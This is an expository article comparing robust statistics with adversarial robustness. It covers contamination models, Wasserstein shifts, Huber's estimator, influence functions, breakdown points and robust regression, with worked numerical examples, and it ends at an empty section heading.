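# Robust statistics and adversarial robustness as defences against corrupted data

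## Two kinds of corrupted data

Robust statistics and adversarial robustness both study how to draw accurate conclusions from data that are partly wrong. Robust statistics is the older field. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the word "robustness" to George Box in 1953 and credits John Tukey with recognising, around 1960, that several standard procedures perform badly when the data depart slightly from their assumptions. Peter Huber's 1964 paper on estimating the centre of a distribution then laid much of the theory's foundation. Adversarial robustness began in machine learning around 2014, when researchers found that they could make a neural network misread an image by changing it too little for a person to notice. Robust statistics assumes that a small share of the data may be wrong by any amount and the rest is sound,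 while adversarial robustness assumes that any item may be wrong, but only slightly.

Both pictures apply to models learned from data. A model is a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. A loss measures the model's error on one example, for instance as the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. Training means choosing parameters that make the average loss over a collection of examples small. Someone may corrupt these examples before training, or corrupt the new inputs given to the model after training.

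Estimation is the simplest form of learning. An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from a list of readings, such as the centre of the distribution they came from. The mean is the number that minimises the total squared distance to the readings, and the median minimises the total absolute distance. These two estimators are enough to show most of the differences between the two kinds of corruption.

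### A few readings, wrong by any amount

Huber described corruption as a mixture. Write P₀ for the clean distribution, the one the data would follow without corruption. The readings actually come from

P = (1 − η)P₀ + ηQ,

where Q is any distribution at all and η, the contamination fraction, is a small number. Each reading comes from P₀ with probability 1 − η and from Q with probability η, and the statistician knows neither Q nor which readings came from it. This is Huber contamination. With 1,000 readings and η = 0.01, ten of them will be bad on average. The actual number varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about three, and the model puts no cap on it, a point that *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) makes explicit.

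In Huber's model, an adversary can add outliers but cannot remove good readings. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a stronger version that permits both, in which the adversary replaces P₀ with any distribution within total variation distance η of it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the probability that a draw from one differs from a draw from the other when the draws are paired to agree as often as possible. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart, because the best pairing makes them disagree on one toss in a hundred.

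Both kinds of adversary are *oblivious*, meaning that they fix their plan of attack before any data exist. Under strong contamination, the adversary first inspects all n readings drawn from the clean distribution, then replaces up to ηn of them with arbitrary values. The learner receives the altered list without being told which values changed. In *Lecture 15*, a set of MIT course notes, Bahng and Zhang (2026) also assume that this adversary has unlimited computing power and knows which algorithm the learner will run.

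Researchers use these names inconsistently. Bahng and Zhang say the strong model is "also known as Huber contamination", but *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines strong, oblivious and Huber contamination separately and ranks Huber's as the weakest. Learning theorists call the strong model "nasty noise". Security researchers say "data poisoning", often for an adversary who sees the sample and adds points to it. Below, "Huber contamination" means the mixture, and "strong contamination" means that the adversary inspects the sample and then replaces some of its points.

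An adaptive adversary sees the data before corrupting it, unlike an oblivious one. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) proved that the two are equivalent when the adversary can only add points, and *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extended the result to a general class that includes replacement. The argument has the learner start with a larger sample and keep a random subset of it. The adversary must choose its corruptions before knowing which points the learner will keep, which makes coordinated corruptions much less effective. Bahng and Zhang put the increase in sample size at a polynomial factor for many tasks. The two adversaries still differ when the exact sample size matters, and *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* established sharp separations between them for the task of testing a mean.

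All of this applies even when nobody is malicious. Suppose a statistician assumes that the data are normal, but the true distribution is within total variation distance η of a normal one. Each real reading can be paired with a draw from that normal distribution so that the two differ with probability at most η. The data therefore look like a normal sample in which someone replaced a fraction of at most about η. Bahng and Zhang use this pairing to show that a method that withstands strong contamination also withstands a slightly wrong model. The corrupted fraction must be below one half, because at one half an adversary can make samples from two quite different clean distributions look the same, and no estimator can tell which one the data came from.

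### Every reading, wrong by a little

To say that a change is small, one needs a measure of size. An input to a model is a list of numbers, and a norm assigns a length to a list of changes. Three norms are in common use:

- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single absolute change.

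A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can be stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 8/255, about 0.03, gives a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a change of size 1 in all three norms. The change to the whole image is far smaller than the change to one number under ℓ∞, but far larger under ℓ1. A bound on the size of a change therefore means little without a stated norm.

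The perturbation ball around an input x is the set of all inputs x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation radius. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the usual game. The learner picks a model, then the adversary, who knows the model and sees the input, moves that input to any point in its ball. The correct answer stays the same. Such a description of what an adversary may change, and by how much, is called a threat model.

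The ball limits each change separately. The Wasserstein distance is the standard tool for limiting changes on average. Like total variation, it uses the best possible pairing of draws from the two distributions, but it measures how far apart the members of each pair are instead of whether they differ. Wasserstein-1 is the average distance over the best pairing, Wasserstein-2 is the root-mean-square distance, and Wasserstein-∞ is the largest distance, so limiting Wasserstein-∞ limits each change separately, as the ball does. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the highest average loss over all distributions within Wasserstein-∞ distance ε of the data equals the average, over the data, of the highest loss inside each point's ball. Adversarial training tries to reduce this quantity.

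The usual symbol for both the contamination fraction and the perturbation radius is ε, and some papers use it both ways within a few lines. A fraction has no units, but a distance has the units of the data, as Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) remark about their Wasserstein bounds in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*. If a voltage is recorded in millivolts instead of volts, a radius of 0.1 becomes 100, while a fraction of 0.01 stays the same. From here on, η is the fraction, ε is the largest distance that any single input may move, and ρ is the limit on the *average* distance. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) also use ρ for this limit in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*.

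### One thousand readings, corrupted twice

Suppose an instrument produces 1,000 readings from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first accident, ten readings, picked without regard to their values, each change to the value 1,000. In the second, a calibration error raises every reading by 0.1.

| | Ten readings set to 1,000 | Every reading raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | about 10 | 0.1 |
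| Change in the median | about 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Share of readings that differ (total variation) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average move (Wasserstein-1) | about 10 | 0.1 |
| Root-mean-square move (Wasserstein-2) | about 100 | 0.1 |
| Largest move (Wasserstein-∞) | about 1,000 | 0.1 |

The ten outliers add 10,000 to the total and so 10 to the mean. Their size has little effect on the median. About five of the ten replaced readings came from below the middle, and the outliers that replaced them sit above it, so the middle position shifts by about five places. Neighbouring values near the centre of 1,000 normal readings lie about 0.0025 apart, so the median moves by about 0.0125. Under strong contamination, an adversary who looked at the list first would replace ten readings from the lower half, which would shift the middle by ten places and move the median by about 0.025. Even that is less than the median's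 ordinary sampling error with this many readings, which is about 0.04.

Neither the median nor any other estimator can correct the calibration error from the readings alone. Normal readings with mean 0, each raised by 0.1, have exactly the same distribution as unaltered normal readings with mean 0.1, so nobody can tell from the list whether the instrument drifted or the quantity really is 0.1. More data would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the shifted mean.

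Contaminating a fraction of the data also imposes a minimum error, though a much lower one. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.025 apart are about 0.01 apart in total variation. An adversary with η = 0.01 can add different outliers to each so that both produce identical data, and any estimator must then be off by at least about 0.012 in one of the two cases. Diakonikolas and Kane prove more generally that, for normal data, every estimator has a worst-case error at least proportional to η, even with unlimited readings and even in Huber's weaker model. In one dimension, the median achieves an error of that order.

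Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, call the two cases partial and full contamination, and illustrate the difference with a distribution that has all its probability at one point. If a share η of the probability moves to a second point, the total variation distance is η however far away that point is, while the Wasserstein-1 distance is η times the gap and can grow without limit. If all the probability moves by a tiny amount ε, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is only ε. Wang and colleagues conclude that one measure cannot serve for both kinds of contamination.

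That is right as a guide to which measure to use, but the two kinds overlap more than the two-point example suggests. The table compares lists, and every entry in the shifted list differs from the original. The underlying distributions differ much less. A normal curve with mean 0 and one with mean 0.1 have a total variation distance of only 0.04, so an adversary allowed to corrupt 4% of the data could imitate the calibration error. A limit on the average move also does not keep every move small. With 1,000 readings and a Wasserstein-1 limit of ρ = 0.1, the total movement may reach 100, and the adversary may apply all of it to one reading. Only a limit on the largest move, which the perturbation ball provides, guarantees that each reading stays near its true value.

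Real data sets can suffer from both kinds of corruption at once. Nietert and colleagues let an adversary change a fraction of the sample arbitrarily and move the remaining readings by ρ on average. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) studies estimation under a similar combination.

### When the ordinary mean is the best choice

Outliers ruin the mean, but Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, proved that no estimator beats it when every reading has shifted a little. Their motivating case is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where differences in imaging technique alter every picture slightly without producing outliers in the usual sense.

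They judge an estimator by its worst-case expected squared error over all true centres and all shifts within Wasserstein-2 distance ρ. An estimator that minimises this worst-case error is *minimax*. Their theorem covers three adversaries: the weakest shifts every reading by the same amount, the next applies the same random rule to each reading independently, and the strongest coordinates the changes across the whole sample. The sample mean is exactly minimax against each of them for every value of ρ, both for normal data and for the wider class of distributions with variance at most σ². The errors in one dimension are as follows.

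| Adversary | Smallest worst-case squared error | With n = 1,000, σ = 1, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | σ²/n | 0.001 |
| Same constant for all | ρ² + σ²/n | 0.011 |
| Independent changes | ρ² + σ²/(n − 1), for ρ above σ/(n − 1) | 0.011 |
| Coordinated changes | (ρ + σ/√n)² | 0.017 |

The mean of the shifted list differs from the mean of the clean list by no more than the typical move, ρ. The clean mean differs from the true value by about σ/√n, so the total error is at most about ρ + σ/√n, and squaring this gives the last row. The coordinated adversary reaches this limit by shifting every reading in the direction of the clean mean's existing error. With the numbers in the table, if the clean mean is 0.03 too high, the adversary raises each reading by about 0.095. Chao and Dobriban complete the argument by constructing increasingly difficult cases in which no estimator can do better.

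The median would do slightly worse than the mean. A constant shift moves both equally, so the median's protection against outliers doesn't help here. For normal data, its sampling variance is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so its squared error in the second row would be 0.0116 instead of 0.011. When a fraction of the data can be arbitrarily wrong, the mean's worst-case error has no limit, so the median does better and estimators of its type are needed.

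Whether the mean is optimal depends on what one assumes about the clean data. If a statistician knows that the readings are uniform on an interval of length one, the best estimator for clean data is the midpoint between the smallest and largest readings. Its squared error shrinks like 1/n², while the mean's shrinks only like 1/n. But the midpoint relies on just two readings, so an adversary who can move readings individually can spoil it. Chao and Dobriban recommend the midpoint when ρ is below roughly 1/n and the mean above that. In their first analysis, they could not show that this rule was the best for shifts between about n^(−1.5) and n^(−0.5).

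The difficulty also depends on which quantity one estimates. Zhu and colleagues call mean estimation under Wasserstein-1 corruption trivial, since the adversary can move the mean by at most ρ, and they study harder targets such as the average of the squared readings. With 1,000 readings and ρ = 0.1, moving a single reading from 0 to 100 changes the mean by only 0.1 but the average square by 10. For regression, which predicts an outcome from other variables, Chao and Dobriban show that ordinary least squares is exactly minimax for prediction error if those other variables are fixed and only the outcomes shift. Zhu and colleagues let the adversary change all the variables, and for that they need different estimators and limits on how widely the data spread.

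*Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) extends the pattern from single numbers to whole curves. It reports the best achievable rate for estimating the height of a density curve at a point from Wasserstein-corrupted data, a problem the 2023 work had left open. Solving it took a few weeks with help from the language model GPT-5 Pro. Classical smoothing, which averages the data around the point, attains the best rate. Only the width of the averaging window has to change, and only once the corruption exceeds a threshold that falls as the sample grows.

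### Corruption before learning and after it

The corruption discussed so far occurs before the estimate is made, while an attack on an image classifier occurs after the model is trained. Blanchet and colleagues argue that this order explains much of the difference between robust statistics and adversarial robustness.

If the contamination came first, the adversary has already moved by the time the statistician sees the data, and the data still hold information about the clean distribution. A natural response is to look for a plausible clean version of the data and fit the model to that. Write θ for the parameters, z for an example and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss. The statistician then solves

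min over θ, min over Q in R, of the average of ℓ(θ, z) under Q,

where R is a set of distributions that the data might have followed before the contamination. Both steps minimise, so Blanchet and colleagues call the approach optimistic. If the shift comes after the decision, the adversary can react to whatever θ the statistician chose. The response is to prepare for the worst:

min over θ, max over Q in B, of the average of ℓ(θ, z) under Q,

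where B is a set of distributions near the training data. This is the form of distributionally robust optimisation, and adversarial training shares it.

With squared loss and a list of readings x₁, …, xₙ, the two problems lead to the two familiar estimators. Blanchet and colleagues take the optimistic example from Jiang and Xie, which minimises the sum of wᵢ(θ − xᵢ)² over θ and positive weights wᵢ, subject to the sum of 1/wᵢ being n². For any given θ, the best weights are inversely proportional to each reading's distance from θ, so a reading 1,000 away gets a thousandth of the weight of a reading 1 away. Substituting these weights leaves the square of the average absolute distance from θ to the readings, which the median minimises.

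In the pessimistic problem, the adversary sees θ and then moves the readings by a root-mean-square distance of at most ρ. The most damaging move pushes each reading away from θ in proportion to its distance from θ, which makes the average loss (s + ρ)², where s is the root-mean-square distance from θ to the original readings. Since ρ does not depend on θ, the best choice is the θ that minimises s, which is the mean. The pessimistic statistician therefore gives distant readings full weight, while the optimistic one discounts them as probable errors.

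The distinction is helpful but less strict than it looks. Wang and colleagues write robust estimation itself as a min-max problem, in which the statistician chooses the estimator with the smallest error under the worst clean distribution and the worst contamination. The two accounts are consistent because they place the statistician's move at different times. The statistician computes the estimate after the contamination but may choose the rule for computing it beforehand, and a strong adversary knows the rule. Worst-case guarantees concern the rule, so they take the min-max form even in classical robust statistics. The min-min problem is a way of finding a good rule. For data with light tails and contamination measured by total variation, Blanchet and colleagues cite a result in which the min-min estimator attains the best possible dependence on the contamination fraction, the dimension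 and the sample size. They leave open whether it does so more widely, for instance under Wasserstein contamination.

The timing of the corruption is also separate from its kind. Chao and Dobriban study small shifts made before estimation. Some forms of distributionally robust optimisation guard against an adversary who changes the relative weight of the examples after training, as happens when a group that was rare in the training data turns out to be common among users. Most methods applied to learned models, however, address either arbitrary changes to a few training examples or small changes to any input after training.

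## Huber's estimator and the influence of one observation

The median resists bad readings but is less precise than the mean when the data are clean. In a 1964 paper, Huber worked out the best compromise between the two for data with a known share of errors, and his solution is still the usual starting point for robust methods.

### Data that are only approximately normal

Gauss justified the method of least squares by assuming normal errors. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Huber remarked that Gauss knew he was making this assumption mainly for mathematical convenience. Later statisticians appealed to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent effects is close to normal. Huber answered that the theorem can explain, at most, why real data are *approximately* normal. This left open what happens if the true distribution differs slightly from the assumed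 one, a question that Tukey and a few others had only just begun to ask.

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected estimates of how often recorded values are wrong because of misplaced decimal points, copying errors or measurements of the wrong thing. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8–12% gross errors. In a set of seismogram readings, 5% were certainly wrong and another 2% were suspect. Hampel concluded that data sets typically contain 5–10% wrong values. These figures are over fifty years old and some came from informal reports, but they are why the examples below use values of η up to 10%.

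Errors this common matter even when they are mild. An estimator's efficiency is the variance of the best estimator divided by its own variance. On clean normal data, the mean is the best estimator and the median's efficiency is 64%. Suppose that a share η of the readings comes from a normal distribution with the same centre but a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The variance of a single reading then rises from 1 to 1 + 8η. At η = 0.1, this is 1.8, and the median is about as efficient as the mean. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, calculates that if the bad readings have a standard deviation of 5, the median matches the mean when only 2.6% of the readings are bad.

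Estimates of spread are even more sensitive to bad readings. In the early twentieth century, Ronald Fisher defended the standard deviation against Arthur Eddington, who preferred the average absolute deviation from the mean. Fisher was right for normal data, where Eddington's measure is 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. But with the same mixture of standard deviations 1 and 3, two bad readings in a thousand are enough to make Eddington's measure more efficient. When 5% of the readings are bad, it is twice as efficient.

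This would be hard to fix by deleting outliers, because about half of these bad readings lie within 2 units of the centre, among the good ones.

### The Huber loss

Huber asked whether minimising some function of the distances other than their squares would give a more robust estimate than the mean. An M-estimator is the value θ that minimises

ℓ(x₁ − θ) + ℓ(x₂ − θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ − θ)

for some chosen loss ℓ. Squared loss gives the mean and absolute loss gives the median. If ℓ is the negative logarithm of an assumed density, the result is the maximum likelihood estimator, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable.

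The derivative of the loss, ψ, shows what each reading contributes. At the minimum, the values ψ(xᵢ − θ) add up to zero, so one can think of ψ as the pull of a reading on the estimate. Under squared loss the pull grows in proportion to the distance. Under absolute loss every reading pulls equally hard, whether it is near or far. The Huber loss combines the two:

ℓ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 if |r| > k.

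The derivative of Huber's loss is ψ(r) = r when the residual r is between −k and k, −k below that range, and k above it. An observation within k of the estimate therefore contributes its full residual to the estimating equation, as it does for the mean, but no observation can contribute more than k in absolute value.

Take the six readings 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 100. Their mean is 25 and their median is 10.05. For the Huber estimate with k = 1, the five good readings lie within 1 of the answer and the sixth pulls with its full allowance of 1. The balance is therefore

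(50 − 5θ) + 1 = 0,

which gives θ = 10.2. If the last reading were a million instead of 100, it would still contribute exactly 1, and the estimate would still be 10.2. Another way to see this is that the Huber estimate is the ordinary mean after every distant reading has moved in to a distance k from the estimate. Here 100 becomes 11.2, and the mean of the six numbers is indeed 10.2.

A common rule, which discards any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean, fails on this sample. The outlier, 100, inflates the standard deviation of the six readings to 36.7, so it lies only 2.04 standard deviations from the mean and the rule keeps it. With six readings, a single outlier can never lie more than 2.04 standard deviations from the mean, however large it is. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025), lecture notes from a course in France, adds that several outliers can hide one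 another in the same way.

The threshold k raises a similar problem, since it has the units of the data and must be set from a robust estimate of their spread. If k is 1.5 times the ordinary standard deviation of these six readings, it is about 55 and the Huber estimate is 21. The usual remedy is to replace the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median, multiplied by 1.48 to make it comparable with a standard deviation for normal data. Here the median absolute deviation is 0.15, which gives k = 0.33 and an estimate of 10.07.

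### The smallest worst-case variance

Huber proved that his loss is the best possible one in a particular sense. Suppose the clean data are normal with a known standard deviation of 1, the contamination fraction η is known, and the contaminating distribution Q is symmetric around the true centre. Huber judged an estimator by its asymptotic variance, which is n times its variance as the sample grows without limit. For an M-estimator this is

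V = (average of ψ²) / (average of ψ′)².

The numerator measures how much the total pull varies from sample to sample, and the denominator measures how fast it changes when θ moves. The statistician chooses ψ to make V small, and an opponent then chooses Q to make it large. Huber proved that the clipped ψ, with a k that depends on η, gives the smallest worst-case V.

Huber used the asymptotic variance rather than the actual one because, in any finite sample, there is a tiny chance that every reading is bad. If an estimator always lies between the smallest and largest readings, the opponent can therefore make its actual variance as large as he likes by moving Q far enough out.

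The proof first considers the opponent's best attack on a given k. A bad reading does the most harm when it adds k², the maximum possible, to the average in the numerator and nothing to the denominator. Any reading beyond ±k does both, so the opponent gains nothing by placing errors at a million rather than at 5, provided both values exceed k.

The next step is to ask which contaminated distribution is hardest for every estimator. If the distribution were known, maximum likelihood would give the smallest possible variance, which is 1/I, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data reveal the centre. The hardest case is the distribution with the least information. Huber found that its density is

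f(x) = (1 − η)/√(2π) · e^(−ℓ(x)),

with ℓ the Huber loss. It follows the normal curve in the middle and falls off exponentially beyond ±k. Maximum likelihood for this density means minimising the sum of Huber losses, so the Huber estimator is the best reply to it. Its contamination also lies entirely outside ±k, so it is one of the worst cases for the Huber estimator. Neither side can improve by changing its choice, which proves the theorem.

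Huber wrote that he had expected much heavier tails. An exponential tail is only a little heavier than a normal one, so the hardest errors to handle are not extreme. Tukey had already made this point in 1960. Huber (2002) recounts in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that Tukey argued users would notice gross departures from normality, and that the practical danger lay in departures they could barely detect.

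The density must have a total probability of 1, and this fixes k:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = η/(1 − η),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal reading falls below x. (*Short course on robust statistics* has this equation right, but a rearranged version a page later contains 1 − 2Φ(k) where it needs 2Φ(k) − 1.) Solving it gives the following values.

| η | Best k | Efficiency on clean data | Worst-case variance, Huber | Worst-case variance, median |
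|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 99% | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 96% | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 92% | 1.49 | 1.94 |

The mean's worst-case variance is infinite in every row. Huber's estimator protects against this, and with k = 1.14 it needs only about 8% more readings than the mean when the data are clean. Tukey thought that efficiencies between 90% and 100% were nearly the same to a user.

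Misjudging η has a modest effect on the worst-case variance. If the statistician assumes η is 10% and it is actually 1%, the worst-case variance is 1.12 instead of 1.07. If he assumes 1% and it is actually 10%, the variance is 1.64 instead of 1.49. The assumption of symmetry has much larger consequences.

### When the errors all fall on one side

Symmetric errors cancel on average, so they make an estimate noisier without moving its centre. An adversary would put all the errors on one side, and a sensor that fails by reading too high has the same effect. One-sided errors bias the estimate, and taking more readings does not remove the bias.

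For the median, the worst case puts the whole share η far out on one side. The median of the mixture is then the point b at which (1 − η)Φ(b) = 1/2, so the bias is

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − η))).

This is about 0.013 at 1% contamination, 0.066 at 5% and 0.14 at 10%. The Huber estimator with the best k for each level has worst-case biases of 0.021, 0.088 and 0.17.

No estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. As before, the adversary can make two clean distributions produce identical data, here with centres 2b apart. The adversary scales each normal curve down by 1 − η and takes the higher of the two at every point. The area under the resulting curve is exactly 1, so it is a possible contaminated version of both distributions, and any estimate must be off by at least b in one of the two cases. Huber proved this in the same 1964 paper, which therefore identifies two different estimators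 as the most robust, the median for bias and the clipped compromise for variance under symmetric errors.

The bias matters more as the sample grows, because the random error shrinks and the bias doesn't. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) measured this in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*. They generated 10,000 normal samples with some readings replaced by the value 4, and computed the standard 95% confidence interval around the Huber estimate with k = 1.345. With 10% contamination, the interval contained the true centre 91% of the time for samples of 20, 67% for samples of 100, and 39% for samples of 200. At 200 readings, the interval extends about 0.175 on either side of the estimate, and the estimate's bias is about 0.18. With 20% contamination and 200 readings, the interval almost never contained the true centre.

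Fraiman and colleagues then looked for the ψ that gives the shortest interval with honest coverage for any Q. They found almost exactly Huber's clipped function, but with a smaller k. For 95% intervals at 10% contamination, k falls from the 1.14 of Huber's theorem to 0.53 with 100 readings and 0.34 with 500, which brings the estimator closer to the median. The interval also has to be wider. With 500 readings it is ±0.24, and more data cannot bring it below the unavoidable bias of 0.14. Without symmetry, the shape of Huber's ψ is therefore still close to optimal, but his values of k and the usual standard errors no longer apply.

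### Influence, sensitivity and breakdown

Frank Hampel developed a different way to measure robustness in his 1968 thesis. He asked how much an estimate moves when someone adds a very small weight of data at a single point x. Write T(P) for the value an estimator reaches with unlimited data from the distribution P, and δₓ for the distribution that puts all its weight at x. The influence function is

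IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)P₀ + tδₓ) − T(P₀)] / t.

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes the influence function as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. For an M-estimator, it is ψ(x − θ) divided by the average of ψ′, so it has the same shape as ψ. For standard normal data, the mean's influence function is x itself, which is unbounded. The median's is 1.25 for any x above the centre and −1.25 for any x below it.

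Multiplying the influence by the contamination fraction predicts the shift in the estimate. For the earlier example of ten bad readings in a thousand, the predicted shifts are 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the mean and 0.01 × 1.25 = 0.0125 for the median, the same as those from the direct count.

The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function, so it measures the most that a very small contamination can shift the estimate, relative to the contamination's size. The breakdown point, which describes large contaminations, is the largest fraction of the data that can be replaced without the estimate becoming arbitrarily wrong. Huber compared the influence function to the effect of a tiny load on a bridge, and the breakdown point to the load at which the bridge collapses.

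| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Breakdown point | Efficiency on clean data | Worst bias at η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 0 | 100% | infinite |
| Huber, k = 1.95 | 2.05 | 1/2 | 99% | 0.23 |
| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.53 | 1/2 | 92% | 0.17 |
| Median | 1.25 | 1/2 | 64% | 0.14 |

The breakdown point of 1/2 follows from the limit on each reading's pull. Bad readings far to the right each pull the estimate right by k, and each good reading can pull it left by up to k, so the estimate stays near the good readings as long as they outnumber the bad ones. In the sample of six, changing two readings to a million moves the Huber estimate with k = 1 only to 10.45. With three readings at a million, the pulls balance at every value from 11 to 999,999. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) proves that the breakdown point is 1/2 for every symmetric loss whose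 ψ is bounded and never decreases.

The same result shows that a high breakdown point guarantees little about accuracy. With k = 100, the Huber estimate of the six readings is 25, the same as the mean. If the last reading becomes a million, the estimate rises to 30, and larger readings move it no further. The estimator's breakdown point is 1/2, the same as the median's, but this estimate is twenty units from the good data.

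Sensitivity has the opposite weakness, since it describes only small contaminations. At 10% contamination, it predicts a worst bias of 0.125 for the median, close to the true 0.14. At 40%, it predicts 0.50, but the true value is 0.97. According to a rule of thumb that *Short course on robust statistics* reproduces from a textbook Hampel co-wrote, the prediction tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to about half of it.

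Hampel also asked which M-estimator has the smallest variance on clean normal data if its sensitivity may not exceed a chosen limit. The answer is once more the Huber estimator, with a k that depends on the limit. The course notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015), where GES stands for gross-error sensitivity, explain the coincidence. For any ψ that never decreases, the worst-case variance in Huber's problem equals

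(clean variance)/(1 − η) + η(sensitivity)²/(1 − η)².

Huber was therefore minimising the clean variance plus a penalty on the squared sensitivity. For k = 1.14 and η = 0.1, the two terms are 1.20 and 0.29, which add up to the 1.49 in the earlier table. The notes describe Hampel's problem as the one with real statistical meaning and Huber's as elegant mathematics. This seems too harsh on Huber's version, because the contamination fraction determines its limit on sensitivity, whereas Hampel's leaves the limit to the statistician's judgement.

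### Extreme inputs in regression

Most learned models predict an output from inputs, and here clipping the pull is not enough. In linear regression, the prediction for an example with inputs x is x·θ, and the residual r is the difference between the actual output and the prediction. An M-estimator chooses θ to minimise the sum of ℓ(r) over the examples. At the minimum, the products ψ(r)x add up to zero, and the influence of an example is

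ψ(r)/(average of ψ′) × (average of xxᵀ)⁻¹x,

where xxᵀ is the table of products of the inputs with each other. The Huber loss limits the first factor. Nothing limits the second, which grows with the inputs. Statisticians call this effect leverage.

Consider five examples with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and outputs equal to the inputs, so the true slope of a line through the origin is 1. In one test, an adversary changes the third output from 3 to 1,000. In another, the adversary leaves the five examples unchanged and adds a sixth with input 100 and output 0.

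| Method | Slope after the output is changed | Slope after the extreme input is added |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 55.4 | 0.005 |
| Huber loss, k = 1 | 1.07 | 0.0015 |
| Huber loss, examples weighted by 1/input | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Least trimmed squares, ignoring one example | 1 | 1 |

The Huber loss deals well with the wrong output, but on the extreme input it does even worse than least squares. The good examples can pull with at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and the bad one can pull with 100. The line therefore moves towards the bad example until that example's residual is almost zero, and the residual no longer shows that the example is bad. Because of such inputs, regression with a convex loss such as Huber's has a breakdown point of 1/n, as *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) notes, so a single example is enough to break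 the estimator.

One remedy is to give less weight to examples with extreme inputs. Weighting by 1/input, as in the third row, limits the influence of every example and brings the slope back to 0.93. The Hampel–Krasker estimator refines this by clipping the product of the residual and the size of the input, so an extreme example keeps its full weight as long as the line fits it closely. Both methods lose information when the extreme input is genuine, because extreme inputs provide the most information about a slope. If the sixth example had the correct output of 100 and every output had noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the slope would be 0.010 under least squares and 0.021 with the weights, even before any clipping.

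Weighting also requires a judgement about which inputs are extreme. This is easy with one input variable, but with hundreds it is itself a robust estimation problem. Loh (2023) takes this approach in *Robust regression revisited*, screening examples on their inputs before applying a modified Huber regression to data whose inputs and outputs may both be corrupted.

Another option is to let ψ fall back to zero for large residuals, so that the estimator ignores gross outliers. Hampel proposed a *redescending* ψ of this kind, which rises in a straight line, stays level and then declines to zero. If ψ levels off at a residual of 1, starts to decline at 2 and reaches zero at 4, the six readings from before give an estimate of exactly 10.0, because the reading of 100 no longer has any influence. In the regression example, a slope of 1 solves the equation exactly.

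The drawback is that the equation can have several solutions. A slope of about 0.0005 also solves it, but that line passes close to the bad example and leaves most of the good ones as outliers. The loss is lower at the correct slope, but an algorithm that starts from the least-squares answer of 0.005 and improves it step by step will stop at the wrong slope. A ψ that declines too steeply also makes the estimate less precise, because ψ′ is negative where ψ declines, and this lowers the average of ψ′ in the denominator of the variance formula. Huber criticised Tukey's *biweight*, a popular redescending estimator, for this, and suspected that it was popular because it looks smooth.

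High-breakdown regression is designed to fit only the good examples. *Least trimmed squares*, introduced by Peter Rousseeuw in 1984, minimises the sum of the smallest squared residuals, for example the smallest half, and ignores the rest. It recovers the true slope in both tests above, but finding the minimum is hard because it depends on which examples are left out. Trying every possible half of 100 examples would take about 10²⁹ fits. The method also has low efficiency on clean normal data, about 7% if it keeps only half of the examples.

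*MM-estimators*, which Víctor Yohai introduced in 1987, are designed to combine robustness with precision. They start from a rough initial fit, use its residuals to estimate the scale of the noise robustly, and then minimise a more efficient loss, often a redescending one. *Short course on robust statistics* suggests least squares or least absolute deviations for the initial fit. In the example with the extreme input, however, both give a slope close to zero, so the procedure would start near the wrong solution. Protection against extreme inputs requires an initial fit with a high breakdown point, which takes more computation.

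Huber doubted that a breakdown point near 50% was always worth these drawbacks. He thought it was as foolish to insist on one uncritically as to use a method with a breakdown point below 5% without thinking. His position is reasonable for routine data with 5–10% errors, but it is less convincing when an adversary chooses the errors, because even a few examples with extreme inputs can then ruin the estimate.

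### Few observations for each parameter

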